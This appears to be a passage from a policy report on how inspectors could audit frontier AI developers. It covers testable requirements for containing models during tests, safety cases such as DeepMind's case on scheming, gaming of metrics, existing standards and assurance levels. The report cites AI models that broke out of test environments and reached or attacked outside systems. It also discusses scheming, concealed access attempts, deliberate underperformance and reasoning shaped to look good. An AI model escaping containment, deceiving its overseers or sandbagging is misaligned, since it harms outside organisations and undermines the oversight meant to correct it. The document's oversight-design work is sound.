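Suppose the aim is to keep a model from escaping its test environment. A *prescriptive* requirement specifies the means, such as running every hacking test on a machine with no network connection. Anyone can check that in minutes, and a small company knows exactly what to buy. But such rules go out of date easily. If next month's tests involve fifty agents that work together across a cloud service, a rule about one isolated machine will either block the test or fail to cover it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call hard standards "rigid and static" for this kind of reason and prefer regulation that sets goals.

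A *performance-based* requirement specifies a result, such as that nothing in the test environment can connect to an outside system. The developer may achieve this however it likes, so the requirement still applies when the equipment changes. But the test becomes less reliable over time, because a stronger model may find routes that the inspector's probes never try, or the test tasks may leak into the model's training data. This failure is harder to notice than an outdated prescriptive rule, because the developer keeps passing even as passing becomes weaker evidence of compliance.

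A *process-based* requirement specifies an activity, such as having someone outside the product team review and sign off the network design before each test. It can outlast almost any change in technology and can be used even where nobody knows how to measure the result, which probably helps explain why companies' frameworks are strongest on procedure. Its weakness is that people can perform the activity and achieve nothing. If releases come monthly, a careful two-day review may shrink to a quick signature without the records looking any different.

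For AI, performance-based requirements seem the best default where someone can measure the harm or a close proxy for it. They need a process for replacing tests that are no longer useful, and every threshold should have an expiry date. Prescriptive rules still suit things that change slowly, such as how long to keep logs. For some narrow technical duties, an inspector may be able to get a proof. *SoK* notes that formal methods can produce machine-checkable evidence that a developer has met a precisely stated technical obligation. For example, a proof could show that a network configuration allows no route out, but formal methods can't establish that the person who signed the review read it.

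### A worked example: models that hack

In the White House accord, the companies promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Mascellino paraphrases this more strictly, as a duty to ensure that the tools do not do so. A company that tried hard but failed would comply with the first wording but not the second. An inspector should therefore start from the signed text and state which reading applies. The requirements below hold the developer to results inside its own test environments, because it controls them.

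"Unintended" is the hardest word to test. If a bank hires a model to break into the bank's own network, the model is hacking, but everyone involved intended it. If a model finds a password in a file and logs in to a stranger's server, it may not have "hacked" anything in the narrow sense, but the clause is surely meant to cover this kind of event. And if the test depends on the developer's intentions, the developer can always decide afterwards that the access was acceptable. Authorisation is easier to check than intention. A model's access can count as unauthorised if the system it accessed was not on a written list before the task began, or if that system's owner had not agreed to the listing.

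The other difficulty is that a "do not" clause requires a behaviour to be absent. *Position* distinguishes bounded claims, such as robustness against specified inputs, from high-consequence claims that something is absent. Behavioural tests can routinely verify the first kind but not the second, so no number of tests will prove that a model never breaks into anything. The inspector can, however, divide the clause into bounded claims about how likely a break-in is and how quickly someone would notice it.

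The incidents behind the clause began in test environments, so the object must include the environment as well as the model. In the six requirements below, "off-list" means unauthorised in the sense just given, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Area | Requirement | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Nothing in a test environment can connect to an off-list system, directly or through another machine | The inspector makes 200 scripted attempts to get out, and a skilled tester spends two days trying | No successful connection |
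| Logging | The environment records every command, connection and use of a password or key, in a store that the model can't alter | The inspector plants 500 marked actions and looks for them in the logs | At least 495 appear within a minute, including every network connection |
| Permissions | Each run of a model holds only the passwords and keys that its task needs | The inspector compares permissions with tasks for 100 runs chosen at random | No key opens an off-list system; at most two runs hold any other surplus key |
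| Behaviour in tests | The model does not try to use an off-list system, even when that would help it finish | The inspector sets 300 simulated tasks in which the easiest route runs through an off-list system | At most three attempts, none of them concealed |
| Incident response | Staff notice an unauthorised access, stop the run and warn the system's owner | The inspector stages four unannounced drills, with a stand-in for the owner | In every drill, staff stop the run within 30 minutes and warn the owner within 24 hours |
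| Remediation | The developer finds and fixes the cause of each real incident | The inspector reads the past year's incident files and replays each incident 20 times | The developer fixed each cause within 30 days, and no replay succeeds |

The pass marks differ because the developer controls some things more than others. It can build a sealed environment, and even one outside connection is the event everyone wants to avoid, so the pass mark for containment is zero connections. Nobody yet knows how to make a model perfectly well behaved, so three attempts in 300 tasks may be tolerable as long as the containment holds. (Whether 300 tasks are enough is a statistical question.) No concealment is allowed either, because a model that hides what it did also undermines the logs and drills.

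The inspector plants actions and checks that the logs record them, because someone who only reads a log can't tell whether it has gaps. The inspector also replays incidents, because a closed ticket doesn't prove that the problem was fixed.

The developer must pass all six. Results aren't averaged, so perfect logs don't make up for an open door. If incident files are missing, the developer fails on remediation.

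The trial with two inspectors might still turn up a problem. For example, the first draft of the containment requirement might lack the words "or through another machine", and the test environment might download software from an approved server that fetches it from the public internet. One inspector passes the environment because the server is on the list. The other fails it because the request reached the public internet through that server. Adding the missing words settles the dispute, but it also requires the developer to load all its software in advance, which will slow its researchers down. Someone should decide whether the stricter requirement is worth the delay, and the new wording at least makes that choice visible.

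A pass is evidence about the developer's test environments and one version of its model, but much weaker evidence about deployments by its customers, who can connect the same model to their own systems with their own passwords. Requirements on permissions and logging in those deployments would have to bind the customers too.

### Safety cases

Passing all six requirements doesn't show that those six are enough. We know from long experience of fires and shocks which requirements are enough for coffee pots, but for a new kind of AI system someone has to argue for them, usually in a *safety case*. A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins and colleagues trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to cars, healthcare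 and high-rise buildings, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their frameworks.

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, such as "this model will not gain unauthorised access to an outside system during testing". Narrower claims support it, and evidence supports those. The case also needs a description of the system and its surroundings, and a list of *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. It must also include arguments that explain why each level supports the one above. Safety cases sometimes lack these arguments. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect them.

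The problem is often the missing argument. Suppose tests show that a model attempts unauthorised access in 1% of tasks, and that containment would fail against 1% of attempts. Multiplying the two to get a rate of one break-in per 10,000 tasks is valid only if containment is no more likely to fail in the tasks where the model makes an attempt than in other tasks. A model might try only when it has found a weakness in the containment, in which case the true rate could be close to 1%.

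DeepMind's case about Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer does not share. Its logic is simple:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developer oversees it).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
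3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to dispute the premises or the terms in them. The six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on this for three months. They worked mostly from public documents and had little contact with DeepMind.

The reviewers first examined the safety case's scope. They couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the bare network or the network with tools, memory and filters. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The case also had no clear end date. This matters because some of the abilities it says the model lacks would make a product more useful, so the developer is working to add abilities that would invalidate the case. The reviewers recommend that such a case state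 what observation would invalidate it.

They then worked out their own routes to harm and compared them with DeepMind's. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed the defeaters, and criticised each other's lists. To challenge the first premise, they looked for severe harm that had not required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

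The CrowdStrike example is a good one because it shows that one change through a trusted channel can do enormous damage before anyone reacts. A scheming model with access to such a channel might need to deceive people only once. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight misses honest mistakes. That is some evidence, though not proof, that it would miss deliberate sabotage.

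The reviewers also examined the evidence behind the labels. DeepMind had cited "threat modelling and examples" for its claim that humans under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. Two of them also tried a more formal method, asking whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, a test that harmless and dangerous models would both pass is not evidence that a model is harmless. They found the method a useful discipline, although its outputs were not directly useful. Finally, the team built counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion.

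A safety case can have a long list of defeaters and still be sound. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's argument into a case that relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards, and publishes a table of defeaters, some still open. Many of them would invalidate an argument that relied only on the model's inability to cause harm, but they matter less where the safeguards would still work against a more capable model. For each open defeater, an inspector should therefore ask which claim it would invalidate and whether anything else supports that claim.

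Safety cases have serious weaknesses. The developer usually writes its own, and someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons that it is. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development until the system's retirement. They compare it with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. But they also complain that AI safety cases tend to begin just before deployment, so their reply supports the method more than it supports existing AI safety cases.

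Safety cases are also slow and hard to reproduce. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, and a developer that changes its model every month would be several versions ahead by the end. Two teams might find different defeaters and weigh them differently, and there is no pass mark to settle the disagreement. So it makes sense to use fixed requirements wherever they fit, and to reserve the safety case for judging whether those requirements are sufficient, which they can't establish themselves.

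### Does measurement invite gaming?

The main objection to testable requirements is that people judged by a number will try to improve the number rather than what it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. A developer could train its model on tasks that resemble the 300 in the behaviour test until it behaves well only on those. It could make its list of authorised systems so broad that the list excludes very little. It could also comply with a requirement to have thresholds by setting them too high to catch anything. Stelling and colleagues concede that their own scoring would not detect this.

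Vague clauses are no safer than precise ones, because a company that may call any safeguard "adequate" doesn't need to game the requirement. Precise clauses also show when a company weakens its commitments. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, but nobody could have noticed the change if the draft had promised only to keep risks "acceptable".

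Inspectors can also make a test harder to game by publishing the requirement but keeping the test tasks secret and replacing them after each inspection. Brundage and colleagues discuss auditors choosing their own metrics and pass marks, which gives a developer less opportunity to tune its system to the test. They also mention pre-registration, in which the inspector records the method and criteria before seeing results. This also makes it harder for the inspector to relax a pass mark to please a client or tighten it after a bad headline.

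Another defence is to choose measures that check one another. If developers are judged only on how many incidents they report, the easiest way to improve is to record fewer. The planted actions in the logging requirement make that much harder. It also helps to measure close to the harm. An inspector's failed attempt to connect out of a sealed environment is hard to fake, unlike hours of safety training, which a developer can inflate without making anyone safer.

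These defences won't stop a developer that meets every pass mark in a way that plainly defeats the clause's purpose, such as the one with half the internet on its list. The inspector therefore needs the power to report that a developer has met the requirements but not kept the clause. Developers will object, with some reason, that this brings back the vagueness the requirements were meant to remove. To limit that vagueness, the inspector should have to give written reasons and identify the gap in the requirements, and a second inspector should review the finding separately. A new requirement then closes the gap for the next inspection.

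## What the standards bodies have ready

A ready-made set of requirements would save a great deal of time for an auditor starting work under the White House accord this month, and results would be easier to compare if every auditor used the same set. California's SB 53 seems to presuppose such standards, since it requires large frontier developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

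Many AI standards exist. Before relying on one, an inspector needs to know what it covers, whether it sets a pass mark for a model's behaviour, and whether a developer could get an accredited certificate against it today. The standards that offer accredited certificates generally cover how organisations are run. The standards on testing describe methods and leave users to set the pass mark.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the testing standards

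ISO and IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI.

A company that adopts the standard first decides which parts of its business the system will cover. It then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI systems against them, and considers how those systems could affect people outside the company. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, event logs and ways for staff to report concerns. The company states which controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out the rest. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems.

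Accredited certificates are available now. The certifier examines the company's documents, then checks whether staff follow them, and returns every year until the certificate expires after three. (A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.)

Suppose a certified company sets itself a limit of 1% on successful jailbreaks. If its tests find 3% and nobody acts on the result, the certifier should record a failure to conform. But if the company sets the limit at 20% and its tests find 15%, it has followed its own procedure, and the standard contains no figure the certifier could use to call 15% too high.

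Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. It later disclosed the four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems. The standard doesn't specify how well a developer must seal a test environment, so these cases don't mean that the certifier made a mistake. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence of containment would have been wrong.

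The certificate is still useful for the parts of the frontier codes on management, such as the internal team required by the accord or the record-keeping required by the EU Code. An inspector could reuse some of the certifier's evidence for those parts if the certificate covers the teams that train and test frontier models. A certificate that covers only a customer-service product would be of little help.

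SC 42 has also published standards on testing. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) describes how to measure the performance of classifiers, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers testing AI systems in general. Its overview came out in 2025, when the part on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) was still a draft. These documents can help an inspector choose a measure and report it properly, but they don't set a limit on how many attacks may succeed. A laboratory can seek accreditation for a particular test method, but that accreditation applies to its measurements and doesn't certify the model.

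### The European standards

In the EU, a *harmonised standard* is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company that conforms to it also meets the legal requirements it covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for writing these standards for the AI Act. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on subjects including risk management, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

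One of these standards, EN 18286:2026 on quality management for high-risk AI, is now in place. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited the standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring the same presumption, even though both standards cover how a company manages its work. EN 18286 is new enough that an inspector may not find accredited certificates against it yet.

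The standards on accuracy and robustness would deal more directly with a model's behaviour, but they are unlikely to contain many universal thresholds, because no single error rate would suit both a tumour detector and a program that marks exams. The provider will probably still have to justify a threshold for its own product.

These standards have legal effects, so it matters who drafts them. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting more open. If a committee weakens a requirement, the people the law protects have good reason to want to know who argued for the change.

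The standards bodies now have more time because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). AI in regulated products, such as machinery, has until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

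The case for the delay is that companies can hardly build to standards that don't exist, and those that adopt EN 18286 now will have almost a year to get used to it before the first deadline. But the delay also means that fewer providers will pay for an assessment before they have to, so assessment bodies will get less practice.

Neither the delay nor these standards apply to frontier models, whose rules the AI Office already enforces. The Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard for those models is published. None exists yet, and someone still has to define phrases in the Code such as "appropriate" access.

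*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, interprets the Code's commitment on who manages systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, a provider must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The report analyses the legal text and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries to produce a detailed checklist. For the measures on resources and a "healthy risk culture", it sets out priorities but no checklist. An inspector can use the report to check whether somebody owns each risk, but will still have to decide what counts as a healthy culture.

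*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares developers' safety frameworks with international risk-management standards. Its contributors came from the University of Oxford, SaferAI, the AI Standards Hub and other organisations. Such a comparison can help a committee see which promises in a framework are already covered by an existing standard, but someone still has to write requirements for the rest.

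Kuch and Kirmes pointed out that the procedures for assessment are more developed than the measures. JTC 21's 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, matches each assessment activity with an existing standard for the body that performs it: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing, 17020 for inspection, 17021-1 for certifying management systems, 17029 for validation and verification, and 17065 for certifying products. The committee prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for third-party assessment of high-risk AI.

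### NIST and CAISI

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility), *map* (understand the system and its setting), *measure* (assess the risks) and *manage* (act on them). Use of the framework is voluntary, and NIST expressly lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. If a developer says it follows the framework, an inspector learns something about how the developer organises its work but very little about its models.

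The current revision is unlikely to change this. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued in July 2025, called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those edits would not add thresholds. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review of progress up to 27 August, doesn't mention a finished revision.

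NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does test models. It has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and, with the UK's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center takes this work as evidence that the government has a working evaluation function, but notes that the public record doesn't show how agencies use the findings. An inspector could use the methods CAISI has published. But CAISI's results are measurements, and a high score on a hacking test isn't enough by itself to determine what safeguards a developer needs.

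NIST's work on standards is at an earlier stage. In 2025 it issued an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, commented on the outline that September, a year after responding to NIST's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. More recently, NIST released an initial draft of SP 800-239, which analyses threats and security gaps in the computing environments of AI data centres. The Wilson Center describes the draft's recommendations as basic. The draft could eventually help an inspector check a promise to protect model weights, but nobody can certify a company against it now.

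### Britain and Singapore

The British government has put more effort into building a market for assurance than into defining what an AI system must do to pass. In September 2025 it published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, backed by an £11 million innovation fund. The roadmap gave priority to the skills and professional standards of the people who carry out assurance. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has publicly released Inspect, its evaluation software. Inspectors therefore have good tools, but no British programme offers an accredited certificate that a frontier model is safe.

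Singapore's programme, AI Verify, is more practical for a company that wants to test a product. Launched in 2022, it groups its tests and questionnaire under 11 principles such as transparency, robustness and fairness. The original software handled conventional models, such as those that classify images or predict a number, so the AI Verify Foundation added a separate toolkit for language models, Project Moonshot, in 2024. A year later, a pilot paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The pilot was useful because the testers examined applications in their actual settings.

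AI Verify deliberately doesn't set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe. Its reports are most useful to a reader who already knows what result would be acceptable. A bank can probably decide what is acceptable for a chatbot that answers questions about its opening hours, but it is much harder to see who should decide for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

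Private companies have moved faster than the official bodies on AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or editing code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also works on insurance for agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

AIUC has since partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that created SOC 2. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The fuller version, Type 2, covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. The accounting firm gives an opinion on controls the company has described; it does not issue a certificate. Corporate buyers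 know these reports well, but even excellent password controls don't stop a customer from talking an AI agent into an improper refund.

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering that pairs the SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The offering includes technical testing of the agent and a retest every quarter. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in this market's growth. But she also argues that better methods won't produce credible results unless the assessors are competent and independent, and she calls for reports to state their scope and limitations.

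Of the schemes available now, this pairing comes closest to what the frontier codes need, because it combines evidence about a company's controls with repeated tests of how a system behaves. But it applies to the agent that a business sells or deploys, so a frontier developer could have its coding agent certified while nobody examined the more capable model its own researchers use. The tests also have to match the danger, because an agent that never leaks customer data might still be able to help with a cyberattack.

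A buyer should therefore find out which attacks the testers tried and what failure rate they accepted. AIUC wrote the standard, so the buyer should also ask whether a recognised accreditation body has examined whoever issued the certificate.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them.

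The proposal led to talks among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

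The companies had first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order for a public-private body stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA's planned tasks match several gaps in the existing standards. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and set up a way to qualify auditors.

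In September, the working group still hadn't settled whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources for the job. The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that SAFA's enforcement powers were also unclear.

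SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December. Even if it opens on schedule, the auditors that companies are due to hire this month under the White House accord will probably be at work before it has qualified anyone.

The case for SAFA is that these companies know the models best and could agree on a common test in months, while an international committee often takes years. Critics quoted by 李 worry that the founders could write rules that keep out competitors, especially those that release open models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum also doubted that another organisation would solve the problem.

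The comparison with FINRA also makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A firm that FINRA expels can lose its business. As described in September, SAFA would have no law requiring developers to join and no agency to stop its members from weakening a rule that had become expensive. It might still write good standards, but someone else would have to enforce them.

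Speed may not be the main obstacle. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. If so, a new body could quickly agree on procedures, definitions and incident reports, but to set a pass mark for dangerous capabilities it would have to wait for better tests or rely openly on judgement. An explicit provisional pass mark with an expiry date would still be better than leaving each developer to choose its own.

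### What is usable now, and what is missing

| Standard or programme | Object | Pass mark for a model's behaviour? | Accredited certificate now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | An organisation's management of AI | No; the company sets its own limits | Yes |
| SC 42's testing standards | Models and systems, depending on the document | No; they describe methods | No, though a laboratory can seek accreditation for a test |
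| EN 18286 (2026) | A provider's quality management for high-risk AI | No | Too new to count on |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023, under revision) | An organisation's management of AI risk | No | No |
| CAISI evaluations | Particular models | No; they report measurements | No |
| British assurance programmes | Assurance providers; the AI Security Institute also tests models | No | No |
| Singapore's AI Verify and Project Moonshot | Models and applications | No; the user judges the results | No |
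| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | An AI agent and the company's controls | Tests every quarter; the buyer should check the failure rate accepted | Certificate available; the buyer should check the issuer's accreditation |
| SAFA | Frontier models and developers, if it launches | None yet | No |

Existing standards give inspectors some help in checking how a frontier developer assigns responsibility, keeps records and reviews its own work. General security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 also help protect model weights, although they don't set a level of protection against theft by a government.

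The following requirements from the frontier codes have no standard in the table that would settle a verdict:

- the level of biological, chemical or cyber capability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model
- how well those safeguards must resist jailbreaks
- how securely a developer must contain a model during tests, and how rarely the model may attempt unauthorised access
- how to show that a model isn't covertly working against its developer
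- how much total risk is acceptable
- what the EU Code means by "appropriate" access, a "similarly safe" model and the "state of the art"
- what qualifies someone to be the external auditor that the White House accord requires

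## What the inspector must be able to see

An inspector's access limits which requirements they can check. Someone who can use only a developer's public chatbot can find out whether it will write malware, but can't check a promise that nothing in the developer's test environment can connect to the outside world. The EU Code never defines "appropriate" access, and a single definition probably wouldn't work, because different requirements call for different evidence.

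### From the public interface to the company's own systems

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluations of frontier models have gone through an API, a connection that lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. This is enough to check whether fewer than 1% of harmful requests get a usable answer, since that requirement concerns what a paying customer can obtain. But it doesn't show why the other requests failed. If a request for malware fails, the model may be unable to write it, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Thieves who copied the model would leave the filter behind, so an inspector who can't tell these cases apart can't say how much harm a theft would do.

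To learn what a model can do, the inspector needs a version without safeguards, because a refusal is not evidence that the model falls below the capability thresholds in a safety framework. A developer can turn off the filters for a tester's account or provide a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. Comparing the versions also shows how much protection the safeguards provide. If the version without safeguards answers 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and the public product answers five, nearly all the protection comes from the safeguards, and the developer should guard the model's weights accordingly.

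A test of the bare model may still miss a dangerous ability if the tester writes poor prompts or gives the model the wrong tools. It also reveals little about how the public version behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

Other requirements concern how a model came to behave as it does. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, lists four claims that a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue: training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never tried it while working inside the company, and its reasoning would reveal an attempt. An inspector who has only the finished model can investigate the tests and perhaps some of the claim about reasoning. To check the claim about incentives, the inspector has to see the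 tasks the model trained on, how the developer scored them, and some of the copies of the model saved during training.

Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which Anthropic reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence. An outsider could question the finished model at length without discovering the error.

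An inspector with access to the weights can retrain the model slightly to see whether an ability it seemed to lack comes back, or look for internal signs that it is deliberately underperforming. But having the weights is not enough to understand them. Training records are also limited, because they cover only the training runs the developer has disclosed. Brundage and colleagues propose *compute accounting*, in which an auditor compares the computing power a company has used with the work it says it did, much as a financial auditor compares invoices with bank statements. They acknowledge that this is technically hard, so less demanding audits will have to rely on what the company reports.

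Requirements on containment, logging, permissions and incident response apply to the company's own systems and staff, so an inspector has to check them from inside the company. Documents can show who signed a release decision, and staff can describe how it was made, but checking whether a sealed test environment is actually sealed requires someone to try to get out of it. Live tests like this can set off false alarms or disrupt people's work, and staff may become guarded or move sensitive discussions elsewhere when an inspector is around. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to combine documents, interviews and live tests, and check them against one another.

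Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is still using a model internally. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this conclusion. But its main example is hard to rebut, because OpenAI's models attacked another company during internal testing in July 2026, and no check on a final version could have prevented that.

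### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how far to rely on their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more of the company and relies less on unverified claims.

| Level | Length and typical access | What it can find | What it takes on trust |
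|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a system, with filters on or off, and a small amount of internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least; partial access to model internals, safety cases, decision records, samples of training logs, and staff in several departments | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | That those areas are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
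| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade detection or break well-studied cryptography |

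The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, an auditor can catch mistakes and negligence but would probably miss a determined fraud. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most attempts at concealment, but it isn't reliable enough for a reader who believes the company would cheat whenever it could and who faces very high stakes. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for such cases, for example verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

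They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might include, for example, any company that has produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

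Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even that is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, so cost is a poor excuse for stopping at AAL-1.

The White House accord appears to need at least AAL-2. Its external auditors are supposed to assess whether a company's internal controls work, and an AAL-1 audit can't detect when staff depart from what the company's documents describe. An auditor who spends three weeks with an API and a folder of policies could give an opinion on the policies but couldn't tell whether the controls work.

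The scheme puts length, access, methods and the auditor's independence on one scale, although they don't always rise together. A tester who has an employee's access for three weeks may see things that an AAL-2 auditor wouldn't, yet stays no longer than an AAL-1 auditor. A reader couldn't tell from either label what that tester is in a position to know. The scale also lacks error rates. Brundage and colleagues describe an AAL-3 conclusion as highly likely to be true, but there is no record of AAL-3 audits to show how often they are wrong.

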